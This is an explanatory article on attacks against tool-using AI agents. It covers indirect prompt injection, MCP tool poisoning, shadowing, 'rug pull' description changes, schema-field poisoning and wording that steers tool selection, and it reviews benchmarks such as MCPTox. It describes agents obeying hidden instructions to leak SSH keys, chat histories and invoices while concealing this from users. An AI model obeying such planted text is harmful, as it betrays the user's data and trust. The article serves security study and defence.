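# Attacks on AI agents that combine jailbreaks and prompt injection with the features of tools

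## How agents use tools, and what jailbreaks and prompt injections are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a file reader, an e-mail program or a database query. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can look up today's prices, edit a file or send a message. Companies now use agents for programming, customer service and office work.

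Two kinds of attack that were first developed against chatbots also work against agents. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content or take actions that its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Either attack usually gets only text out of a chatbot, but it can get an agent to take an action. Tools also give an attacker more places to put the text of an attack, since the agent reads each tool's description before using it and the output afterwards.

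### One request through the loop

Take a harmless request: "Find the museum's opening hours and e-mail them to Ana." The agent has a web search tool, an address book and an e-mail tool. The developer guide Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the sequence for the company's Claude models. Applied to the museum, it runs like this:

1. The application sends the model the definitions of all three tools, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request.
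2. The model plans. It needs the hours, then Ana's address, then a message, and it picks the search tool because the description fits the first of these.
3. The model writes the arguments, here a search query, and stops with a signal that it wants a tool.
4. The application runs the search. The model takes no part in this; all it can do is ask.
5. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again: the original messages, the model's own reply and the new result.
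6. The model continues from there. It asks for Ana's address, then for the e-mail tool with a recipient and a text filled in, and finally answers the user without requesting another tool, which ends the loop.

Step 5 is important because the application resends the whole conversation each time. A sentence from the museum's web page is therefore still in the model's input two calls later, along with the address book entry, when the model writes the e-mail.

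The model also never receives a tool's code, only its written definition and its output, so it can't check a false description against the code. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers. The model can then run several searches and read all the results before the developer's application receives any output, so the developer can't inspect each result before the model reads it.

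### Tool definitions and the Model Context Protocol

A definition for the e-mail tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Sends an e-mail from the user's account. Use it only when the user wants a message to go out.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Address of the recipient" },
      "body": { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the message" }
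    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

A tool's metadata consists of its name, description and schema. The description states what the tool does and when the model should use it. The schema lists the parameters, their types and which ones the model must fill in, and can include a description of each parameter.

Most of this is free prose, and developers have good reason to write a lot of it. Anthropic's guide *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well a model uses a tool, and recommends at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when the model should use it and when it shouldn't. Honest descriptions therefore contain instructions to the model, which makes dishonest ones hard to spot, since an imperative sentence could appear in either.

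Until late 2024, developers mostly wrote tool definitions themselves, for their own applications. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets an agent load definitions that other people have written. The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes three parties. The host is the application the user sees, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, on the user's own machine or on the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a component whose only job is to maintain the connection to that server.

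Tool use relies mainly on two messages, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. The client sends `tools/list` to a server and gets back an array of tool definitions. The host does this for every connected server and merges the results into a single registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the host sends `tools/call`, with the tool's name and arguments, to the server that offers it, and adds the result to the conversation. In the museum example, the search tool could come from one company, the e-mail tool from another and the address book from a hobbyist's package. The model reads the text from all three together, even though their publishers may not know of each other.

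Two details of the current specification, in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), affect security. A tool's name only has to be unique within its own server, so two servers can both offer a tool named `search`, and the host has to tell them apart. A server's list of tools can also change over time. A client that has subscribed to notices of such changes will typically fetch the new list, and the host then updates what the model can use, even mid-conversation. The model may therefore read definitions that differ from the ones the user looked at.

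The July 2026 revision also removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier versions had, so each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that has to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, can return an identifier as ordinary text in a result, and the model has to copy it into the arguments of the next call.

The specification contains safeguards. Clients must treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on how the tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A human should always be able to deny a call, and clients should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Most of these safeguards are only recommendations, though, and the Model Context Protocol overview leaves each application to decide how to use the model and manage the text it receives. How well an agent protects its user therefore depends largely on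 the host's developer.

### One stream of text

The context is all the text the model reads at a given step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, a set of tests for attacks on agents that use MCP, write the model's input as

(p_sys ⊕ T, q, O)

where p_sys is the system prompt, T the list of tools, q the user's request and O the sequence of observations so far, which includes every tool result. The sign ⊕ stands for joining two strings end to end. Nothing more elaborate than that happens to the tool list: the client pastes names and descriptions into the system prompt.

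Anthropic's API works similarly. Anthropic says that when a developer supplies tools, the API builds a single system prompt with the tool definitions first and the developer's instructions after them. A search tool description written by a third party therefore ends up in the part of the context that carries the most authority. The application returns tool results, by contrast, in a message with the user role, inside blocks labeled as tool output.

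*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how models are usually shown who wrote what. Special tags divide the text into roles, such as system, user, the model's own reasoning and tool output, and each role has a rank. System prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But the tags are themselves part of the input, and the model follows the ranking only as far as it has been trained to.

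In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and has no separate channel for instructions. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter intends the whole CV to be treated as data, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction. He thinks there is a good chance that programmers will never fix prompt injection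 the way they fixed SQL injection.

Ye and colleagues tested how much the tags affect the way models represent roles internally. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in the tags of five different roles, and trained a simple classifier (a "probe") to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With correct tags, the probe gave the passages of model reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent with all the tags removed and 85 percent with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. The probe's ratings depended on how the text read, and changing the tags had little effect.

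The same held for text inside tool tags, which matters most for agents. When the researchers put text that read like a user's request inside these tags, the probes gave the tool role less than 20 percent probability in every model tested. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent when the probe measured the least role confusion to 70 percent when it measured the most.

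Probes need access to a model's internals, so this evidence comes from models that researchers can inspect, and commercial ones may differ. It helps explain why models that score almost perfectly on injection tests still fail against determined human testers. As Ye and colleagues point out, a model can resist an injected command either because it registers that the text came from a tool or because it recognises a familiar kind of attack from its training. These two reasons look identical from outside, but only the first would carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues read the evidence as showing that current defences rely mostly on the second.

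### Who attacks whom

The easiest way to tell a jailbreak from a prompt injection is to ask who is working against whom, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

In a jailbreak, a user, or a developer who builds on the model, tries to get around the rules of the company that provides it. That person wants help with something the company has trained the model to refuse, and words or arranges the input so that the model complies.

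In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. For example, the museum's web page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI system reading it to send the user's contacts to an outside address. The user's request is harmless, but the agent reads the instruction along with the opening hours and, if it obeys, sends the contacts to that address.

A model can in principle learn to refuse the request in a jailbreak based on its content, because the request is objectionable whoever makes it. An injected request may instead ask for something ordinary, such as sending an e-mail, which an agent must be able to do to be useful. That request is wrong because of where it came from, so safety training aimed at harmful content offers little protection against it. A third party can also combine the two attacks by planting a request that the model would refuse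 even from its own user. The attacker then has to get the model both to follow an instruction from an illegitimate source and to do something it would normally refuse.

Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who helped popularise the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. According to his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak tries to subvert the model's own safety filters, whereas a prompt injection targets an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. An attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins the two. This includes direct prompt injection, in which the user's own input overrides the developer's instructions, for example to make an application reveal its system prompt.

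Not everyone follows Willison in separating jailbreaking from prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's text is disguised as something of higher rank. Readers comparing studies have to check how each one defines the terms.

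Research on indirect prompt injection dates from early 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. But companies had begun to connect chatbots to search engines, e-mail and documents, so an attacker without access to the victim's chat could leave text where the model was likely to fetch it. The team demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser, including text hidden from the user. They also tested the attack on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves.

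They described planting text in web pages and code repositories that a model might later retrieve, in e-mails sent straight to an assistant, and in snippets that users copy into a chat themselves. They compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running a stranger's code, and warned that injected text could control whether and how an application calls other software. Their demonstrations were individual examples, which showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

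### Where outside text gets in

In 2023, people worried mostly about attacks through content that a model retrieves. MCP made attacks through metadata possible as well. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested twelve ways of connecting models to MCP servers. Eleven were agent frameworks, the software between the protocol and the model that assembles the context and runs the tool calls. They identify three fields through which a server's text reaches the model, each at a different time.

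The model has the tool's description from the start, while it plans. Hidden instructions in a tool's metadata are called tool poisoning, and they can influence the agent before it has called any tool. The model uses the schema's descriptions of individual parameters when it writes its arguments. In the museum example, one of these is the short text that explains what belongs in the "to" field. The model receives the result after the tool has run. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the frameworks pass all three to the model word for word, without checking them.

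An attacker may be the publisher of a tool or someone who wrote the content it retrieves. The publisher of a malicious search tool controls everything it returns. Even a trustworthy search tool returns whatever the museum's web page contains, and an attacker may have written that page. Choosing tools carefully protects only against malicious publishers.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's result can contain images, audio and links to further material as well as text. It can also be an error message. For example, if a tool rejects a date because it is in the past, the client should pass the error message to the model so that the model can correct the call and try again. The model therefore receives text from the server, with advice on what to do next, even when a call fails.

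### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the evidence on these attacks is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Each study defines success in its own way, and the rate depends heavily on that definition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

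One problem is the number of tries. Their main example is a study that reported 89 percent success for its own jailbreak method and 31 percent for a rival. The first figure counted a goal as reached if the method, given 392 sampled answers to choose from, produced a success. The second rested on one answer per goal. If a single try works 1 percent of the time, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

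1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

so a model that resists 99 times in 100 can show up in a results table as almost defenceless. Neither number is false. An attacker who can retry cheaply cares about the second; a user whose agent reads one bad web page cares about the first.

Another problem is the judge, often itself a language model, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then the rate a study should expect to report is

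TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The judge's errors raise the measured rate to 60 percent for one system and lower it to 46 percent for the other, so anyone reading the results would think the second one safer.

It is harder to say at what point an attack has happened with an agent than with a chatbot. The model may write a tool call that serves the attacker, the application may run that call, and private data may then reach a place the attacker controls, which is called exfiltration. Shaikh and Montaruli separate the later stages. They planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server that recorded whatever reached it. Of the 9,215 runs they classed as either vulnerable or resistant, 2,113 were vulnerable, a success rate of 22.9 percent. In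 64.9 percent of the vulnerable runs, the evidence was that the agent had sent a call that served the attacker. In another 23.0 percent, the server logged contact without the secret, and in the remaining 12.1 percent it received the secret.

The overall rate would drop to about 8 percent if only runs with contact with the server counted, and to just under 3 percent if only runs in which it received a secret counted. But those figures would make the agents look safer than they were. In 1,067 of the runs without contact, the agent had called a tool on the malicious server itself, which the experimenters had built to log the call and return a dummy answer. In a real attack, the attacker would already have whatever the agent wrote into that call.

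Shaikh and Montaruli criticize earlier MCP benchmarks for checking only whether the model produced a matching tool call, though Zhang and colleagues did run real tools, both benign and malicious, in theirs. Shaikh and Montaruli's own figure of 22.9 percent excludes 237 runs that ended in technical errors or in refusals by a provider's content filter. Depending on how one counts those runs, the figure could be anywhere from 22.4 to 24.9 percent.

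## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

An attacker who publishes a tool can put instructions to the model in its description. This is the best-known form of tool poisoning. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer named and demonstrated the attack in *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for AI agents.

Tool poisoning is a kind of indirect prompt injection. The agent typically reads the descriptions of its tools before it starts on the user's request, so a poisoned description can influence the agent even if it never calls the tool. The hidden line on the museum's web page, by contrast, can influence the agent only if it opens that page.

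### Why agents follow a poisoned description

The model never sees a tool's code, so it has to accept the description of what the tool does and needs as true. Legitimate tools often have requirements. For example, a booking tool's description may say that the agent must first use another tool to look up a customer number. An attacker can write a false requirement in the same form, such as one telling the agent to read a private file first.

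In a separate post about the discovery, Beurer-Kellner traces the problem to developers treating descriptions as passive labels, when the combined descriptions of all connected tools act as part of the model's standing instructions. A sentence in one tool's description can therefore change how the model uses every other tool. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the protocol sets no maximum length for the description field and places no restrictions on its contents.

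Users rarely get a chance to notice instructions hidden in a tool's description. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, showed Beurer-Kellner that a tool existed but not what its description contained. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, but an application can do so without displaying their full descriptions. Displaying them wouldn't always help. Shaikh and Montaruli's catalogue of attacks includes text in invisible characters, which reach the model but don't appear on screen.

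### The Invariant Labs demonstrations

Invariant Labs' first experiment used a tool that took two numbers to add and a free-text note. The tool's description contained instructions to read certain files before each use, copy their contents into the note, and hide this by explaining addition to the user. One file held settings for the user's other MCP servers, often including login details. Another held the user's private SSH key, which can give access to remote computers. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent followed the instructions and sent the files' contents to the malicious server.

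Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed only a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the key. The agent could already read files and call tools, and it did both as the description directed, without breaking into anything.

In the second experiment, the agent never had to call the malicious tool. The researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending e-mail and a malicious one with another adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false claim about how the e-mail tool worked. The agent then sent every e-mail to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. It never mentioned this to the user, so the change was visible only in the arguments of the call. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing". In the museum example, the hobbyist's address book package could redirect the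 message meant for Ana, even though the e-mail tool comes from a reputable company and works correctly.

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025), published six days after the first post, combined shadowing with a change of description. The user's agent was again connected to two servers, a trusted one for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and an attacker's, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool had a harmless description when the user installed and approved it. The second time the attacker's server started, it supplied a different description, which contained false instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. Clients that showed a description at installation didn't tell users about later changes, so the user had no reason to look again.

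From then on, when the user sent a WhatsApp message, the agent addressed it to the attacker's number and added the chat history it had already loaded. Isolating the malicious server's code would have made no difference, because the code did nothing harmful. The data also left through WhatsApp, which the user had chosen to trust. WhatsApp's encryption protects messages between phones, but the agent had legitimate access to the readable text.

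The user still had to confirm the message, and this time the confirmation window included all of it. But the window identified the recipient only by phone number, which few people would check against their contacts. It also showed only a short greeting, because the stolen text was out of view past the right edge.

Invariant Labs didn't report how many attempts its demonstrations took, and it used the posts to promote its own security products. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible against popular software, but not how often they would succeed. Other researchers soon confirmed the basic finding.

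### "Line jumping"

Later in April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits described the same weakness in *Jumping the line*. It called the attack "line jumping" because the attack takes effect before the checks that should stop it. The clients and models it tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed malicious instructions in tool descriptions.

In one example, a tool description contained the false claim that every command on the user's computer needed a certain prefix. The prefix was itself a command that opened the user's home folder to anyone with an account on the machine. An agent that accepted the claim would add the prefix to commands it ran through other, legitimate tools.

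Trail of Bits argued that poisoned tool descriptions break two of MCP's security promises. The first is that a tool can do harm only when the agent calls it, which is why, under MCP, the user is asked to approve each call. A poisoned description takes effect without a call to the malicious tool, so the user never gets a chance to refuse. The second is isolation between servers. Each server has its own connection and can't communicate with the others, which should limit the damage if one of them is malicious. But the model reads text from all of them and can carry out one server's instructions with another server's tools.

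Willison commented on Invariant Labs' findings in the same month and connected them to the "confused deputy", an older problem in computer security in which a program with legitimate authority lets someone without it direct how that authority is used. An agent acts with the user's permissions, but anyone whose text it reads can influence how it uses them. Willison warned that MCP tools can easily combine private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, which he considered especially dangerous.

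Asking the user to approve each call to a legitimate tool is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Many code editors let users turn off approval for commands. Users who leave it on often consult an assistant because they don't know the subject well, and someone new to a programming language is unlikely to spot one harmful addition in an otherwise reasonable command. Trail of Bits compared this kind of oversight to a rubber stamp.

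The company also outlined attacks that do harm through the text the model writes. A tool description could lead the model to suggest code with subtle security flaws, or to omit certain warnings when it summarises alerts for an engineer. Neither attack needs a suspicious tool call, so a defence that inspects only tool calls would miss both.

A follow-up post, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), covered tool descriptions with instructions that take effect only when triggered. When a chosen phrase, which can be as ordinary as "thank you", comes up in conversation, the model forwards everything said up to that point. The trigger can also be the appearance of valuable data, such as an access key. Someone who tries such a tool briefly before adopting it may see nothing wrong.

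These accounts date from 2025 and describe the attack as happening when a client connects to a server. The Model Context Protocol has since dropped the opening handshake, but a client must still obtain a tool's definition, including its description, before the model can use the tool.

### Instructions in other fields

The description is the obvious place to hide text in a tool, and most early research examined only that field. In *Poison everywhere*, a post for the security company CyberArk, Kosman (2025) tested whether other parts of a tool's schema would also work. Kosman changed the software that generates tool definitions to place an instruction in a different field each time, then observed what Cursor's agent did.

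The attack failed when the instruction was in the field for a parameter's data type, because Cursor rejected the definition as invalid. When the instruction was in the list of required parameters, the model tried to follow it, but Cursor blocked the resulting call because it contained an unknown parameter. The other two attempts succeeded. In one, Kosman added a field that isn't part of the standard format, and Cursor still passed it to the model. In the other, a parameter's name alone made the model fetch a private file and fill in its contents, with no malicious text in the description or any other field.

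Kosman calls this "full-schema poisoning". The tests were single examples in one client, so they give no success rates. The model itself resisted none of the four attacks, but Cursor's format checks stopped two. Kosman notes that the MCP specification doesn't require clients to check data types as strictly as Cursor did. The parameter name is the hardest to defend against, since a scanner that looks for commands in descriptions would find nothing.

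### Descriptions that change after approval

The WhatsApp demonstration depended on a server that changed its tool description after the user had approved it. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it to a known problem with public software package registries, where a publisher can upload a harmless package and add malicious code in a later version. With MCP, the publisher may only need to change the text of the description, without changing any code.

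Someone can publish a useful tool with a harmless description, wait until many people rely on it, and then add malicious instructions to the description. Beurer-Kellner expects many attacks to start this way. The attack can reach even people who would refuse to install a tool with an obviously malicious description. Careful review at installation doesn't prevent it unless the client also detects later changes, for example by pinning the approved version.

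Microsoft (2026) describes how this could happen in a company's finance department. The staff use an agent that can look up approved suppliers, read and send e-mail, and check bank details through an outside company's MCP server. The manager responsible for the service reviews and approves the server, but nobody does a separate security review. A developer later updates the server. The tool keeps its name and the summary that users see, but its description now contains an instruction, disguised as a fraud check, to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each request.

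An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, which the analyst is allowed to see, and sends them to the outside server, which the company has allowed it to contact. The server returns a plausible answer and records the invoices for the attacker. Each step looks normal on its own, so the company's monitoring may raise no alarm. Microsoft presents this as a pattern rather than a particular breach. It reports that such techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but doesn't identify any affected organisation.

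Attackers can also avoid the approval step by installing the server themselves. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February on malicious packages in npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Besides stealing credentials directly, the malware set up its own MCP server on the victim's computer and added it to the settings of any AI coding assistant it found there. Its targets included Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. The server offered three tools that looked like ordinary programming aids. According to SC Media, their descriptions contained instructions to collect passwords and access keys from the victim's files so that the malware could send them out later. Criminals were using tool poisoning within a year of its disclosure.

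### MCPTox: measuring how often it works

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. It appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026, but the sixteen models it tested are mostly from 2024 and 2025. The researchers ran four of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for twenty settings in total.

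The researchers collected 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. For each test case, they added one poisoned tool to a server's real tools, put the whole list in the model's system prompt, and gave the model a harmless request. They wrote the cases with help from language models and checked each by hand to make sure that one of the real tools could carry out the harmful action. The AAAI version reports 1,348 cases, but its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497.

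In every case, the attacker's aim was to get the model to misuse one of the real tools. Wang and colleagues chose this design because a call to a trusted tool attracts less suspicion, and because a new and unknown tool often lacks the permissions needed to do damage. They divided the attacks into three types:

| Type of attack | What the user asks for | What the model does if the attack succeeds | Average success rate |
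|---|---|---|---|
| Function hijacking, explicit trigger | What the poisoned tool claims to do, such as telling the time | Uses a real tool for an unrelated, harmful action | 36.7% |
| Function hijacking, implicit trigger | Something else, such as creating a file | Uses a real tool for a harmful action that the description presents as a necessary step | 26.7% |
| Parameter tampering | Something a real tool does, such as sending an e-mail | Calls the right tool but changes an argument, such as the recipient | 46.7% |

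Parameter tampering worked best. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is harder for a model to detect because the user wanted the call and only one value in it is wrong. Invariant Labs used the same method in its e-mail and WhatsApp demonstrations.

The average attack success rate over all twenty settings was 36.5 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable model at 72.8 percent, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9 and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the average at 34.3 percent. The lowest rate was 5.1 percent, for a mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with its reasoning turned off.

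Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, since they are better at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, because they could turn its reasoning on and off without changing anything else:

| Version of Qwen3 | Success rate with reasoning | Success rate without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8b | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| 14b | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 32b | 58.5% | 23.7% |
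| 235b | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Reasoning made the model much more vulnerable at every size. The evidence about size is weaker, since the 14b version did better than the 8b version and the largest version did better than the 32b one. A weak model may also have a low attack success rate because it fails to apply a rule from one tool's description while using another tool, not because it is cautious. The pattern doesn't extend neatly to newer models either. When Shaikh and Montaruli tested models from 2026 on a wider range of attacks, the highly capable Claude Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.4 percent.

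Models hardly ever recognised and refused the attacks in MCPTox. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that focuses on harmful content, whereas the attacks use legitimate tools for ordinary actions. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked.

The researchers also added stock phrases from well-known prompt injections to the descriptions. One phrase raised the average success rate by only 2.0 percentage points, and another by 2.6. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them raised the success rate for parameter tampering from 47.7 to 53.7 percent, while the other lowered it to 6.4 percent. The model seems to have learned to reject one familiar phrase, not the kind of instruction that came with it. That would fit Ye and colleagues' view that current defences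 rely largely on recognising known attacks.

### What counted as success

The MCPTox researchers gave each model its tools and a request, then examined which tools it chose and which arguments it filled in. They did not measure whether the calls caused harm. A real application might have asked the user for approval, or the call might have failed. Shaikh and Montaruli's criticism of earlier benchmarks therefore applies to MCPTox.

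The definition was strict in one respect. If the model was misled by the description but called the poisoned tool itself, Wang and colleagues recorded a failure because they did not consider such a call stealthy. These cases made up 18.9 percent of failures. If that share held across all twenty settings, counting them as successes would raise the average from 36.5 percent by about 12 percentage points. Shaikh and Montaruli did count calls to the malicious server as successes, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable, even apart from the difference in models.

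### Why injections for tool results fail in descriptions

Before MCPTox, the standard tests of indirect prompt injection placed the attack in a tool's result. One of these, InjecAgent, is a 2024 benchmark with 1,054 test cases. Wang and colleagues moved InjecAgent's injections into tool descriptions to see whether they could reuse such attacks to test for tool poisoning.

The injections almost never worked there. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning, they succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, while the attacks written for MCPTox succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. Without reasoning, the rates were 0.0 and 14.0 percent.

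Wang and colleagues attribute this to when the model reads the text. A tool's result arrives in the middle of a task and is the newest thing in the context, so the model may act on a command in it immediately. When the same command is in a tool description, it is part of a long list that the model reads before it has a task. Nothing connects the command to the user's request when that arrives, and the model ignores the command.

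This is a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. The two sets of attacks differed in their wording and goals as well as in how they related to the user's request. Wang and colleagues also report no result for InjecAgent's injections in their original position on the same model, so it isn't clear how far the success rate fell. They ran the comparison on only one small model.

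In a second WhatsApp experiment by Invariant Labs, the attacker had no server of their own and could only send the victim a message, which the agent would read as a tool result. The text that had worked in a tool description failed when the researchers put it in a message unchanged. They had to adapt it to the message before the agent leaked the user's contacts, and they found this attack somewhat harder overall.

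Invariant Labs' explanation partly conflicts with that of Wang and colleagues. Invariant Labs suggested that models may have learned to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results are also less prominent in the context. Wang and colleagues hold that results are more prominent because they are the most recent. Both could be partly right, since a description may carry more authority while a result is more recent, but neither team tested its explanation.

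An agent that resists injections in tool results may still follow a poisoned description. A developer who copies old test cases into descriptions could get an attack success rate close to zero and wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

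## Steering which tool the agent picks

A poisoned tool description can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool. Other attackers want the agent to call their tool instead of a legitimate one. If it does, they receive the arguments the agent writes, such as an address or a message, and control what the agent reads next. Metadata that leads the agent to pick the tool over the alternatives is enough, without any hidden instruction.

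Many tools do the same job. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) studied the metadata of 367,174 tools from five public MCP registries. After removing duplicates, they counted 288 tools for sending e-mail, 169 of them named `send_email`.

### Retrieval and selection

No model can read hundreds of thousands of tool descriptions before each step, so agents with large catalogues choose a tool in two stages. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls these stages retrieval and selection.

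Retrieval relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. A program called a retriever computes an embedding for the user's request and one for each tool's name and description. It keeps the k tools that come closest to the request:

Top-k(q; D) = the k documents d in D with the highest Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d))

Here q is the request, D is the library of tool documents, f_q and f_d are the functions that compute the embeddings, and Sim is a measure of similarity between two embeddings, such as the cosine of the angle between them. In the selection step, the model reads the k documents and picks a tool.

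Suppose a user asks when a museum opens on Sunday, and the catalogue contains five honest tools. The scores are invented:

| Tool | Description | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| `opening_hours` | Tells when museums, shops and restaurants are open | 0.81 |
| `place_finder` | Finds places and gives their address and opening times | 0.74 |
| `web_search` | Searches the web | 0.52 |
| `venue_record` | Returns the record for a venue | 0.47 |
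| `currency` | Converts an amount from one currency to another | 0.08 |

If k is 3, `venue_record` never reaches the model, even if museums maintain its data and it has the most reliable answer. Without touching the code, its author could change the description to "Returns opening hours and ticket prices for museums". The score might then rise to 0.79, which would put the tool in second place and push `web_search` off the list. A retriever only compares texts, so a tool's rank depends on its description and not on how well it works.

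An agent with only a few tools can skip retrieval and give the model every tool's description. An attacker then only has to get the model to select the tool they want.

### How models choose between equivalent tools

When several tools would do the job, models choose between them in surprisingly arbitrary ways. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of a tool with identical descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in the list in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second copy correctly.

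Li and colleagues found the same tendency in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, each model picked the one listed first at least 92 percent of the time.

The researchers then varied one part of the metadata at a time and balanced the order of the tools. Changes to the parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. In one test with two identical e-mail tools, they renamed one tool's `to` field to `recipient_id`, and the models chose that tool only 1 to 10 percent of the time. When they renamed the field to `receiver` instead, the models chose the tool 35 to 51 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, whereas the request contained an e-mail address. The models also chose a tool more often when its description explained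 the parameters.

The user's request did affect which tool the models picked. When a user wanted to copy someone in on an e-mail and only one tool had a `cc` field, every model picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Small differences in wording and order determine the choice when several tools fit equally well, which must be common in a registry with 169 tools called `send_email`. Li and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so an agent that reasons first might choose more carefully.

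### Look-alike names

An attacker can give a malicious tool a name similar or identical to that of a trusted one. MCP allows two tools to have the same name if they are on different servers.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a tool's name alone does little to get the tool called. Only 6 of their 29 estimates for the effect of a name were distinguishable from zero, compared with 23 of 28 for parameters. But they compared common honest names with less common honest ones and did not test impersonation. A familiar name could still mislead the person who installs the server or approves a call. The name matters most where software relies on it to tell tools apart, as in WebMCP, a proposed standard for tools on web pages.

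### Promotional wording

Faghih and colleagues tested whether advertising works on models by offering them two functionally identical tools and adding a promotional sentence to the description of one. They ran each case with the tools in both orders to cancel out the models' preference for the tool listed first. A model could call both tools, so the two tools' usage shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

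The most effective sentences combined a claim that the tool was better than others with a request that the model prefer it. With one such sentence, GPT-4.1 used the promoted tool correctly in 78.3 percent of cases and the plain one in 10.5 percent, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio was almost the same for Qwen2.5-7B. Combining several kinds of promotion raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models.

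Other claims had smaller effects, which depended on the model. GPT-4.1 used a tool over four times as often as its rival if the description said it was actively maintained, while Qwen2.5-7B used it less than twice as often. GPT-4.1 also used tools more often if they were described as developed by Google or trusted by many users, but these claims made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B. Raising the claimed number of users from ten thousand to ten million only increased the ratio of the tool's use to its rival's from 1.25 to 1.27.

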